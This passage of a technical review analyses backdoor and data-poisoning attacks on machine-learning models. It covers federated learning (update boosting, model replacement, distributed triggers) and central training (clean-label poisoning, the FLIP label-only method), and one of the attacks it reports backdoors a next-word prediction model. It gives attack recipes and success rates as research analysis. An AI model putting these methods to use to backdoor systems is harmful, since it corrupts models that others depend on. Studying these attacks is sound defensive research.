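| The update boosted tenfold | 15 | 1.5 |
| The boosted update, after the server clips it to length 2 | 2 | 0.2 |

The unboosted update is a little long but could pass for one from an honest client with unusual data. It produces only a tenth of the shift. The boosted update produces the full shift but is fifteen times as long as any honest one. Boosting gains the attacker almost nothing if the server clips updates, shortening any that exceed a set length. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) reports that clipping considerably limited the backdoor attacks known at the time.

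This trade-off is the best argument for calling backdoors visible, but the attacker may not need the full shift. A factor of four would produce an update of length 6 and a shift of 0.6. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that, for a model that predicts the next word in a sentence, the success rate stayed high at factors well below the 100 required for full replacement.

A backdoor also takes a smaller update when its trigger contains a rare word and its target word is common. One of their word-prediction attackers needed an update of length 53.3 to make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" reduced the length to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer word "palatable" increased it to 89.5.

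In the sketch example, a boosted update is longer than an honest one only if the desired shift is greater than 0.1, since ten times 0.1 is 1. An attacker who wants a small change to the model can therefore boost without sending an unusually long update. Attackers can also constrain their training so that the update resembles honest ones. Both founding studies tested this strategy, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general aim of model poisoning.

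### One client, one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. In the first, 100 clients with uneven data trained a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the server picked ten clients each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a wall with vertical stripes. These triggers are part of the scene, so nobody has to alter the image file to activate the backdoor.

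The second task was predicting the next word in Reddit posts. Each of the 83,293 users was a client, and the server picked 100 of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word.

In both tasks, the attacker multiplied its update by about 100. For word prediction, this matches the 100 clients in each round. In the photograph task, only ten clients took part in each round, but the server moved the model a tenth of the way towards their average, which in effect divided each update by 100.

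A single attacker that boosted its update planted the backdoor in one round. The backdoor's success rate rose immediately to almost 100% in both tasks, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested an attacker that poisoned its training data but did not boost its update, and it failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

The photograph test was narrow. For each backdoor, it used only three pictures that the attacker had not trained on, rotated and cropped to make 1,000 versions. The experiment also favoured the attacker by giving it every training picture with the chosen feature. If honest clients hold similar pictures, the attack still works but the backdoor fades faster.

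How long the backdoor lasted depended on how often training on honest data updated the same parameters. Striped walls worked better than green cars, perhaps because green cars look more like the cars in honest clients' data. In the photograph task, the success rate fell after the attack and later rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that honest training first moved the model away from the attacker's solution, then to another one that also contained the backdoor.

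The word-prediction task showed no such dip. About 94% of that model's parameters represent individual words, and clients change only those for words in their own posts, so they barely change the parameters for a rare trigger. Even a weak backdoor with a common opening, "like driving", worked more than 20 rounds later.

They also gave attackers several clients and measured the average success rate over 100 rounds. Poisoned data could then plant a backdoor without boosting, but the attacker needed far more clients.

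| Task and result | Share of clients needed with boosting | Share needed with poisoned data alone |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, the same high success rate | 1% | 20% |
| Word prediction, 50% success rate | 0.01% | 2.5% |

For word prediction, 0.01% of clients is about eight and 2.5% is about 2,100. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure for poisoned data, 400 clients, or about 0.5%. On either figure, an attacker needs at least fifty times as many clients without boosting as with it.

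Data poisoning worked less well for the backdoor most like the corner mark. The attacker added a fixed pixel pattern to five of the 64 pictures in each training batch and labelled them as birds. Model replacement planted this backdoor, although the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary pictures to stop its copy of the model from classifying nearly everything as a bird. With poisoned data alone, the model classified 10% of the marked pictures as birds, which matches the share of real birds in the dataset.

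By the departure test, the photograph attacker's update was crafted even before boosting, because the attacker made six passes over its data at an initial learning rate of 0.05, while honest clients made two passes at 0.1. The comparison with poisoned data therefore isolates the effect of boosting less cleanly than the arithmetic does.

### One misclassified sandal

Bhagoji and colleagues also studied a single attacker, but with a different goal. In their main experiment, the attacker wanted the shared model to classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker, while still classifying other sandals as sandals. The picture had no trigger. The training data was Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, divided evenly among ten clients that all took part in every round.

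The attacker trained its copy of the model on one picture of a sandal labeled as a sneaker, then multiplied the resulting update by ten. The shared model's confidence that the sandal was a sneaker rose from 0.63 in round 2 to 0.99 in round 4. The model still learned to classify other clothing well.

The attack had more side effects in other experiments. On census records, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, it lowered accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. It also lowered the clothing classifier's overall accuracy when there were ten target pictures instead of one.

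Bhagoji and colleagues tried a version without explicit multiplication. The attacker accounted for the server's division during training, adjusting its update until a tenth of it would be enough. The attack achieved its goal in only four rounds out of ten. It took about 2,000 training steps per round, roughly four times as long as honest training, so the server might have dropped the client for being late.

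They then compared boosting with poisoned data. They added up to 1,000 copies of the sandal, labelled as a sneaker, to the attacker's training set of about 6,000 pictures. Some versions used exact copies and others added a little random noise to each. The attack was "completely ineffective", which they attributed to dilution. In earlier research on central training, about 50 poisoned examples had been enough to produce a confident wrong answer.

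Boosting the update from this poisoned data didn't solve the problem, because it multiplied everything the client had learned, including about ordinary clothing, and made the shared model worse. Bagdasaryan and colleagues boosted whole updates without this damage. The derivation suggests that the difference depends on the stage of training. Early on, the attacker's boosted update already contains a full step of ordinary learning, and the honest clients add most of another step in the same direction, so the model overshoots. Near convergence, there is little ordinary learning left to double.

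Another reason the sandal experiment is a harsh test of data poisoning is that the nine honest clients held thousands of correctly labelled sandals. Many of these must have resembled the target, and they pushed the model back towards the right answer in every round. Honest data don't oppose a corner mark in this way, so the failure is better evidence about changing the label of an ordinary picture than about planting a trigger.

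The experiment also complicates the picture of a boosted update as a very long one. Even after boosting, the attacker's update had more values near zero than an honest update, and its values spanned a smaller range. Changing the answer for one picture took only a small shift. Two other signs gave the attacker away:

- A server with some labelled test pictures could add each client's update to the shared model separately and measure the result. With the attacker's update, accuracy was always more than ten points below that of the shared model.
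- The distances between the attacker's update and the honest ones shrank from round to round, while the distances among honest updates stayed about the same.

When Bhagoji and colleagues increased the number of clients to 100 and had the server pick ten at random each round, the wrong answer sometimes disappeared in rounds that included only honest clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues criticise the attack, arguing that the attacker must take part in every round to keep the backdoor in place.

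### How two experiments became a general rule

Neither study showed that every backdoor needs boosting. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors with poisoned data alone when the attacker controlled enough clients, and Bhagoji and colleagues never tested data poisoning with a trigger. Later authors often repeated the conclusions without mentioning these limits.

According to Lyu and colleagues (2020), Bhagoji and colleagues demonstrated that model poisoning is much more effective than data poisoning in federated learning. Lyu and colleagues mention that there was a single attacker, but not that the demonstration involved only one picture, used no trigger, and took place in a system of ten clients with evenly mixed data.

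*On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest version of this claim. Citing Bagdasaryan and colleagues, it states that "Backdoors need Boosting to become effective", and it calls boosting compulsory for backdoors triggered by a natural feature such as a car's stripes. Yet the same section describes pixel-pattern backdoors that used no boosting and evaded most clipping defences. It also classifies a backdoor without boosting as data poisoning, which suggests that such backdoors can work.

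In *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue that an attacker with a small fraction of the clients cannot just send its backdoored models, because the other updates would dilute them and the shared model would soon lose the backdoor. They argue that the attacker must wait until the shared model has nearly converged and then boost its updates. The boosting matters for their defence, which looks for abnormal updates.

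A 2026 review by Nguyen and colleagues also changes the meaning of the result by presenting the sandal experiment as a counterargument to the view that backdoors are harder to detect than label flipping. But Bhagoji and colleagues found that the poisoned data had no effect, which doesn't show that it could be detected.

Other authors treat boosting as one option among several. Li and colleagues call it the most straightforward way to plant a backdoor by model poisoning, and list data poisoning as an alternative. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) describe three kinds of backdoored update. One is unusually long, another differs from honest clients' updates mainly in direction, and the third hardly differs from them at all.

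Benchmarks have moved in the same direction. *BackFed* uses model replacement for single-round attacks, but mainly tests attacks spread over many rounds, which it treats as more practical. *BackDFL* (2026), which covers federated learning without a central server, includes model replacement among several strategies and gives the attacker 15% of the clients.

The general rule leaves out three conditions. The first is that the attacker controls very few clients. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* found that, without defences, success depended largely on the attackers' share of the clients. If four of the ten clients in the sketch each sent the same unboosted update of length 1.5, the shared model would shift by 0.6 in one round, compared with 0.15 for a single client.

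A single client needs a crafted update only if it also has just a few rounds to act. The factor of $K$ comes from making the whole shift in one round. An attacker who participates in every round can make a smaller shift each time, provided that honest training doesn't undo the shifts faster than they accumulate.

Finally, the server has to use plain averaging, because boosting is meant to cancel the division by the number of clients. Bhagoji and colleagues tested two combining rules without that division. Krum adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, and against it a boosting factor of two was enough instead of ten. The other rule takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. Against the median, the attacker didn't boost at all, and the model still classified the sandal as a sneaker with a confidence of nearly 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. That attacker had trained on just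 one mislabelled picture, so a client that held only that picture and followed the prescribed procedure might have sent much the same update.

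## Can clients plant a backdoor by training normally on poisoned data?

Federated averaging trains the shared model, approximately, on all the clients' data at once. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, write its goal as minimising

$$F(w)=\sum_k p_k\,F_k(w),$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the average loss of model $w$ on client $k$'s data, and $p_k$ is that client's share of all the training examples. Adding up the clients' averages in these proportions gives the average loss over one big pool of examples. If every client took a single plain gradient step per round, averaging would reproduce exactly the step that one computer would take on the pooled data. Clients usually take many steps between averages, so the match is only rough, but it is close enough to explain why label flipping and backdoors need such different amounts of poison.

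Take a group of sketches that the model can't tell apart. A share $q$ of them carry the donut label and the rest carry the circle label. If the model gives them all a donut probability of $p$, its average loss on the group is

$$-(1-q)\log(1-p)-q\log p,$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. For label flipping, the group includes every similar circle that an honest client holds, so the model's answer changes only when $q$ passes one half.

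For the corner mark, the group consists of marked circles. If the attackers hold $A$ of them, labelled as donuts, and honest clients hold $H$, labelled correctly, then $q=A/(A+H)$. Honest users don't draw the attacker's pattern of white pixels in the corner, so $H$ is zero and $q$ is 1 for any positive $A$. The model that best fits the pooled data therefore contains the backdoor even if the attackers hold only a tiny part of it.

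Training may not get that far. At first the model's output doesn't depend on the corner, so it classifies a marked circle like any other circle, and the attackers' labels are a small minority among circles. The model has to learn to detect the mark before it can label marked and unmarked circles differently. Every marked sketch contributes to that learning, and the attackers' share of the pool determines how much the model learns in each round. A small share can therefore teach the association, but it needs more rounds.

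### From one round to many

The dilution example also shows how small pushes add up. It ended after one round, with a marked circle's donut score at 2 and its circle score at 6. Suppose the same client takes part again in the next round, and honest training leaves both scores alone. The client now starts from 2, trains its copy up to 11 again, and moves the shared model a tenth of the remaining distance, to 2.9. After $t$ rounds the donut score is

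$$11-10\times 0.9^{\,t},$$

which passes 6 in the seventh round. The client has never multiplied its update.

The result would be very different if the nine honest clients also held marked circles with the right label. Each of them would train its copy back to a donut score of 1 in every round, so the average would be (9 × 1 + 11)/10 = 2 after every round, however long training went on.

Seven rounds is optimistic because the example assumes that the client's copy learns the mark completely each time and that honest training never disturbs the result. We need experiments to find out how far real systems fall short of these assumptions.

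### Ten clients that follow the protocol

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested this directly with their ten sketch clients. They took a small image-recognition network pretrained on a large collection of photographs and trained it centrally on 40,000 sketches until it recognised 97.5% of new ones. Then they froze all of it except the last layer, which has 12,810 parameters, or 1.3% of the network. In each of 50 rounds, all ten clients trained this layer for one pass over their own data, and the server combined the results by plain federated averaging, weighted by data size. The malicious clients changed their data but otherwise followed the protocol.

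| Malicious clients | Marked sketches, as a share of all training data | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy | Relabelled circles, as a share of all training circles | Flipping success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.4% | 97.6% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 97.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 6.8% | 21.9% | 97.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 31.3% | 97.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
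| 100% | 20.0% | 54.7% | 96.8% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

The share of circles relabelled explains why three malicious clients flipped 12.6% of the test circles, while a later attack by five, half of all the clients, achieved nothing. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew the malicious clients afresh for each run, and the clients' data was uneven. The group of three happened to hold 888 of the 1,381 training circles, while the group of five held only 296. The honest clients in the second run had 1,085 correctly labelled circles, so the false labels were far short of a majority.

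In the run with three malicious clients, false labels were in the majority, yet the model still classified most test circles correctly. One reason may be that the relabelled circles were unlike the test circles, since the one-half rule applies only to inputs that the model can't tell apart. Perifanis and Pavlidis had given the clients the sketches that were hardest for the model to classify. The test circles were ordinary, and the model's central training had included 403 of the 500. The success rate was also still rising slowly, from 11.8% in round 40 to 12.6% in round 50. When every client relabelled its circles, the model misclassified more than half of the test circles by round 6.

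The backdoor's success rate rose much more smoothly with the amount of marked data. Three clients whose marked sketches made up 6.8% of the training data raised the success rate to 21.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. Even with every client malicious, clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. A single malicious client had almost no effect. The model classified about 33 of the 4,500 marked test sketches as donuts, compared with 19 when nobody attacked.

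Dilution can't fully explain why the backdoor remained weak. The last run had no honest updates to dilute the attack, but the success rate still took 38 rounds to reach 50% and ended at 54.7%. The frozen layers are a likely cause. They had learned to recognise drawings, and the last layer could use the mark only as far as those layers already detected it. Perifanis and Pavlidis point out that training the whole network would make the attack easier, because the earlier layers could learn to detect the mark. More rounds would probably have strengthened the backdoor too, since the success rate rose by four points in the last ten rounds when half the clients were malicious.

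They ran each configuration only once, so small differences in the table mean little, but a rise from 0.4% to 21.9% is too large to dismiss. It is enough to show that clients can plant a backdoor while following the prescribed training, although the backdoor failed on most marked sketches and needed three clients out of ten.

### When honest clients hold the right answers

The corner mark is an easy case for the attacker because it doesn't appear in honest clients' data. Many backdoors use inputs that do occur in honest data, such as green cars. Two older studies varied the amount of this honest data.

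Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients taking part in each round. The attackers wanted the model to classify 7s by 30 chosen writers as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers. Sun and colleagues compared having one attacker in every round (equivalent to 3.3% of clients) with having one in every tenth round (0.33%). The attack weakened once the attackers' share fell below 1%. Targeting more writers also made the attack harder, because the model had to learn more errors and honest clients had more examples that corrected them.

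These attackers boosted their updates, so the experiment doesn't test poisoned data alone. But it shows that boosting isn't always enough. If an attacker returns only occasionally, the backdoor may disappear between attacks because honest clients keep training on the right answers.

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) chose inputs that honest clients were unlikely to hold, which they call edge cases. In one experiment, they labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, they took 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, whose handwriting differs from that in the training data, and labelled them as 1s. In a third, they labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. In the simplest version of the attack, the malicious client mixes such examples with ordinary ones and trains exactly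 as prescribed.

Training normally on poisoned data planted lasting backdoors without boosting, provided the client's dataset had the right proportion of rare examples. With too few, the attack was weak, and Wang and colleagues give this as the reason earlier attacks with poisoned data alone had failed. Using only rare examples also worked poorly. When the client attacked less often, the model learned the backdoor more slowly, but still learned it if training went on long enough. The pooled-loss argument predicts this when the attackers' share affects the speed of learning more than the end result.

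Wang and colleagues then gave some of the rare examples, correctly labeled, to honest clients. They tested five tasks, including photographs, digits and text, with the attacker holding all of the rare examples, half of them, or a tenth. On every task, the attack weakened as honest clients received more of the examples, but it was still fairly strong when the attacker held half. This fits the idea of a tipping point near one half, though only loosely, because the attacker and the honest clients didn't take part equally often.

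The Southwest attack does not alter any pictures. The attacker relabels planes as trucks, which is label flipping on a smaller scale, restricted to a kind of plane that no other client has. It still behaves as a backdoor, because the model continues to classify other planes correctly. The amount of poison an attacker needs therefore depends less on whether the attacker adds a mark than on how many similar, correctly labelled inputs the honest clients hold. An attacker needs more poison for Bhagoji and colleagues' sandal, because honest clients hold many similar images, than for the corner mark, which few if any honest images contain.

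### Larger tests without boosting

*BackFed* provides a broader comparison under plain averaging. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, and the server selected clients at random. When selected, a malicious client poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in every training batch. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds. One test used CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 clients, and the other used handwritten characters from 3,550 writers. The first five rows below give the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. For comparison, the last row shows an attack in which all the malicious clients took part in a single round and boosted their updates.

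| Attack | Photographs | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| The same fixed mark on every malicious client | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| A mark split into pieces, one per client | 37.8% | 0.2% |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| A small patch optimised against the current model (A3FL) | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| Subtle changes produced by a trained generator (IBA) | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| A fixed mark with boosted updates, in one round | 99.4% | 87.6% |

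Without boosting, attackers who took part repeatedly got a fixed mark to work on more than half of the attempts. Boosting was faster, achieving more in one round than the unboosted mark did in 300. The figures for optimised triggers overstate the effect of poisoning. IBA's changes already fooled the model on up to 60% of the photographs before any client had sent a poisoned update, so part of its final success rate reflects a weakness the model had from the start.

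The backdoors also varied in how long they lasted. On photographs, the fixed mark kept a success rate above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack stopped, compared with 48 on handwritten characters. Rare inputs lasted 198 rounds on handwritten characters, but on photographs their success rate barely reached 50% even at its peak. *BackFed* suggests that rare inputs generally last longer because the model ties them to features it can reuse, whereas a fixed mark is an isolated association that ordinary training gradually removes. Only the handwriting results support this.

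*BackFed* doesn't fully isolate the effect of poisoned data, because its rules let malicious clients change their learning rate and the number of passes they make over their data. Some of their updates may therefore count as crafted under the departure test. A later study controls these settings more tightly.

### One attacker or four

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, investigated why distributed triggers seem to work so well. In this attack, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later shows the model the whole trigger. Researchers had credited the splitting with making backdoors stronger and longer-lasting, but the original experiment compared four attackers using pieces with one attacker using the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues added a case with four attackers who all use the whole trigger.

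Their system had 100 clients, of which the server picked ten at random each round for 200 rounds. A lone attacker therefore took part about 20 times, and four attackers made about 80 appearances between them. None of them boosted an update. The mark was a group of four thin bars in the top-left corner. These are the success rates for the complete mark, averaged over five runs:

| Training data and type of network | One attacker | Four attackers | One attacker, 100 honest rounds later | Four attackers, 100 honest rounds later |
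|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple network | 86.7% | 99.3% | 81.6% | 97.5% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 41.5% | 92.0% | 18.4% | 67.3% |
| Clothing, simple network | 63.9% | 97.8% | 62.3% | 96.1% |
| Clothing, convolutional network | 29.9% | 94.4% | 19.0% | 79.3% |
| Photographs, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | 87.0% | 17.2% | 53.2% |
| Photographs, VGG-11 | 46.3% | 81.1% | 23.7% | 60.8% |

(A convolutional network is a type designed for images. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are larger networks of this type.)

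On digits and clothing, the attackers made two passes over their data at the same learning rate as honest clients, who also made two. They differed only in fixing how many marked pictures went into each batch. So a client that trains essentially as told can plant a working backdoor even when it is one in a hundred, although success varied widely between runs. On photographs, the attackers departed from the prescribed training by making six passes. But the extra passes weren't needed to plant the backdoor, since four attackers in a preliminary run reached a success rate of 72.7% with two passes, compared with 83.8% with six.

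The lone attacker did far better here than the one in the sketch experiment, which failed despite taking part in all 50 rounds. Each attacker had roughly a tenth of the weight in the rounds it joined. An important difference is that Lian and colleagues' clients trained the whole network, so its early layers could learn to detect the mark. This supports the idea that the frozen layers limited the sketch attackers, though the experiments also differ in their data, their marks and the proportion of examples that the attackers poisoned.

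Adding attackers raised the attack's success rate in every run, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 points depending on the configuration. Splitting the mark among the same attackers had much less effect. On photographs with ResNet-18, four attackers who each used a piece of the mark reached 86.4%, almost the same as four who used the complete mark. Lian and colleagues also recreated the original comparison, in which the attackers boosted their updates and attacked one after another. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers with pieces retained 8.5 points more success than one attacker who attacked once, and four with the complete mark retained 22.8 points more. One attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the four with the complete mark, so most of their advantage came from the number of poisoned updates.

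Splitting the mark also changed what the model learned. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the complete mark's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete mark. This is because the pooled data in the split attack contain four separate patterns but never the whole mark. Each pattern always comes with the attacker's label, so the model learns several small backdoors.

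The position of the pieces also affected the result. When Lian and colleagues moved them to the four corners of the photographs, attackers with pieces beat attackers with the complete mark by 7.1 points at the end of the attack and by 16.6 points after 100 honest rounds. It isn't clear whether the distance between the pieces or their position at the edge of the photographs caused this.

In one case, attackers did benefit substantially from breaking the rules. On the small convolutional networks, attackers with pieces of the mark who made the prescribed two passes often failed, averaging 36.0% on digits and 40.6% on clothing. When they made six passes, the gap between split and complete marks disappeared. This may help explain why the split mark failed on handwritten characters in *BackFed*, which also used a small convolutional network. *BackFed* attributes the failure to random selection,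 which rarely puts the attackers in the same round. But Lian and colleagues also selected clients at random, and their split mark worked on photographs.

### What the attacker has to design

A client does not always have to depart from the prescribed training to plant a backdoor. Clients that followed it planted backdoors in models trained on sketches, digits and pictures of clothing. These attacks still required deliberate design, because they worked only when the attacker chose the poisoned data well. The attacker had to find a mark or a type of input that honest clients lacked and mix it with enough ordinary examples. If the attacker used a mark, the trainable part of the network had to be able to detect it.

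Departing from the prescribed training still lets an attacker succeed with fewer clients or in fewer rounds, and model replacement can work with one client in one round. It may also be the only practical option in very large systems. The lowest share of attackers in Lian and colleagues' experiments was 1%, ten times the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning in a system with millions of phones. By the pooled-loss argument, a smaller share should mainly slow the attack down, but at 0.1% training could end before the model learns the backdoor, or honest updates could erase it between the rounds in which attackers take part. In a consortium of ten hospitals, by contrast, a single malicious member makes up 10% of the clients and may take part in every round.

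Published labels don't reliably show which attacks use ordinary updates. Lian and colleagues classify 12 of the 19 studies of distributed backdoors they reviewed as poisoning local data only. But according to their own notes, at least two of these, including the original distributed attack, multiplied updates by as much as 100 in some experiments. Because the label "data poisoning" describes only how the attacker made the poison, one has to check the number of passes, the learning rate and the scaling factor to find out whether normal training could have produced the update the server received.

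## Can a backdoor be planted in central training, where nobody submits updates?

For most models, one party collects the data in one place and trains on it, unlike in federated learning. Much of that data comes from strangers, who upload photographs, write web pages or label images for a fee. An attacker among them can supply bad examples or bad labels, but doesn't submit updates. In the notation of the departure test, the trainer computes $T(w, D)$ itself and the attacker controls only part of $D$, so any backdoor that results must come from the prescribed training.

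The simplest attack uses the sketch attacker's method but puts the marked and relabelled images straight into the trainer's dataset. Gu and colleagues, who introduced backdoors in 2017, mainly studied attackers who ran the training themselves. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced the attack by changing only the data. Their trigger was a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern in one corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph. About 75 poisoned photographs out of 50,000, or 0.15%, were enough for a very effective backdoor. The lone malicious client in the sketch experiment poisoned 2% of all the training data with almost no effect, although only the last layer was trained in that experiment.

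Central training also averages, since each step follows the mean gradient over a batch of examples. In this experiment's batches of 50, one poisoned image accounts for a fiftieth of the step. But training ran for 100,000 steps, or 100 passes over the data, so 75 poisoned images would appear 7,500 times. As with the sketch attacker's corner mark, no honest examples counteracted them.

The attacker has no equivalent of boosting in central training, because it can't multiply a gradient that the trainer computes. It can still add more examples or choose ones that produce larger gradients. Boosting cancels the division in federated averaging, which is possible only because clients send the updates themselves.

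### Keeping the labels correct

Someone inspecting the data can detect this attack by its false labels. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls such attacks dirty-label, as opposed to clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label.

Adding the trigger to images that already belong to the target class doesn't work well. When Tsipras and colleagues did this to 1,250 photographs, a quarter of the images in a class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. This is because a photograph that the model already classifies confidently produces almost no gradient, as the $p-e$ calculation shows, so the model learns little from the trigger in its corner.

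They solved this by making the poisoned images harder to classify. In the more effective of their two methods, they changed the pixels slightly, in the direction that most increased another model's loss on the correct label, and then added the pattern. The result still looks like a bird to a person, but the pattern is now the easiest way for the model to get the label right. With 75 such images, the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes, and clean accuracy did not appear to change. The model's loss on the same images without the pattern stayed high throughout training, so the model was relying on the pattern rather than the bird.

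Adding a little random noise to the images helped the attack, but heavy noise ruined it by leaving almost no recognisable object. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the model then learns to use the pattern only when it has no other cue, whereas an attacker needs the pattern to override a clearly visible object.

Routine data preparation can also defeat a trigger. Trainers often randomly crop and mirror images to add variety, which made the pattern in one corner essentially useless. Repeating it in all four corners fixed this. A fainter pattern needed about 300 images, but the attacker could train the model with the faint version and attack with the full-strength one. Whenever the faint pattern worked on more than 20% of attempts, the full-strength pattern worked on nearly all of them.

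A better trigger can further reduce the amount of poison needed. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a pattern calculated from a fixed formula, so the attacker doesn't have to train a model to design it. Adding the pattern to 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, or 0.04% of the training set, produced success rates of up to 95.72%. No pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

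Some trainers collect their own images and pay other people to label them. *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, by Jha, Hayase and Oh, showed that an attacker among the annotators can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels, without touching the images. In the paper's main example, the attacker wants the model to recognise ordinary trucks but classify trucks with a trigger as deer, even though no training image contains the trigger.

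Their method, FLIP, chooses false labels that make training on clean images resemble training on triggered ones. It has three steps:

1. The attacker privately trains a backdoored model, called the expert, on the ordinary data plus copies of the trucks with the trigger and the label "deer". It saves the expert's parameters at many points along the way.
2. Starting from one of these saved models, $\theta_k$, the attacker computes two alternative training steps. One uses a batch that includes triggered trucks and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same batch without the triggers, but with adjustable labels that can be split between classes, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. It leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

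$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2},$$

   and repeats this from many saved models. The denominator keeps the long steps of early training from dominating.

3. The attacker turns the split labels back into ordinary ones. It ranks the images by how strongly the adjusted label favours a wrong class over the true one, and flips as many labels from the top of the list as it wants.

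The victim then trains normally on the clean images with the altered labels. The last-layer calculation gives a rough idea of how this can work. Training on one truck relabelled "deer" teaches the model to associate that label with the truck's features. Training on many carefully chosen trucks can push the model in roughly the direction that the trigger would.

The attack's strength depends heavily on the trigger. Jha and colleagues measured these success rates on CIFAR-10 trucks, averaged over ten runs. Without any flips, clean accuracy was between 92.4% and 92.6%.

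| Trigger | Success with 500 flips | Success with 1,500 flips | Clean accuracy with 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint wave pattern over the whole image | 87.2% | 99.8% | 89.9% |
| Small patches in all four corners | 99.6% | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| Three altered pixels | 10.8% | 29.9% | 88.9% |

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the result for the wave pattern. Flipping 1,500 labels, or 3% of the training set, made the model classify 99.73% of triggered trucks as deer and lowered clean accuracy from 92.57% to 89.47%. For three other pairs of classes, such as dogs and cats, the success rate was between 94% and 99%. When the trigger was a patch in only one corner, the success rate was 32.4%, so FLIP may be a poor way to plant a trigger like the sketch attacker's corner mark.

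These flips look much like plain label flipping. Of the 1,500 flipped labels, Dey and Islam counted 1,297 on trucks and 1,209 changed to "deer". But the attack depends on which trucks the attacker relabels. When Jha and colleagues chose trucks at random, they needed roughly ten times as many false labels to plant the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell rapidly. Random flips mostly train the model to confuse trucks with deer, whereas the flips selected by FLIP train it to respond to the trigger.

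The 3.1-point loss in accuracy under FLIP means about 310 more errors on the 10,000 test images. If most of those errors are on the 1,000 truck images, FLIP also does some of the damage of a plain label flip.

The attacker also needs access to much of the training data, and the attack weakens as that access shrinks. Researchers disagree about how much the attacker must know about the victim's model. Jha and colleagues found that labels designed for one network, ResNet-32, achieved 98% success against the related ResNet-18. Success fell to 40% when the victim instead trained the last layer of a large pretrained network. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found FLIP highly sensitive to the choice of network. They also report that, across six datasets, existing label-only methods often have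 to lower clean accuracy by more than eight points to reach a 50% success rate.

Even with these limits, FLIP shows that label flipping can also be a backdoor attack. The model learns to respond to a trigger even though every training input is unchanged. A federated client could train normally on labels chosen this way, but it would control only its own labels, while FLIP selects from the whole training set.

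Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a trainer labels clean images with the predictions of a "teacher" model and trains a "student" on them. Researchers had considered this a defence, because an ordinary backdoor in the teacher doesn't carry over to the student. In one test by Jha and colleagues, a backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time in the teacher worked only 0.2% of the time in the student. A version of FLIP that adjusts the teacher's predicted probabilities, without rounding them to a single class, did transfer the backdoor to the student.

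### Using features that are already in the images

Attackers who can choose any trigger have an easier task because they can pick a feature that some training images already have. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* gives the example of photographs taken on cloudy days. If an annotator labels them all as deer, the model may learn to classify any cloudy photograph as a deer. The attack on Southwest Airlines planes worked the same way.

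The pooled-loss argument explains why the paper requires the backdoor feature to be rare and simple. The attacker should relabel every image with the feature, since any that keep their true labels train the model against the backdoor. The feature must therefore be rare enough that this takes few false labels, and simple enough for the model to learn before it fits the labels some other way.

The paper's own feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values in a square in the bottom-right corner. The attacker calculates this sum for every training image and relabels the images with the highest sums. Later, the attacker can activate the backdoor by slightly changing the corner of any image, or by using an image whose sum is already high.

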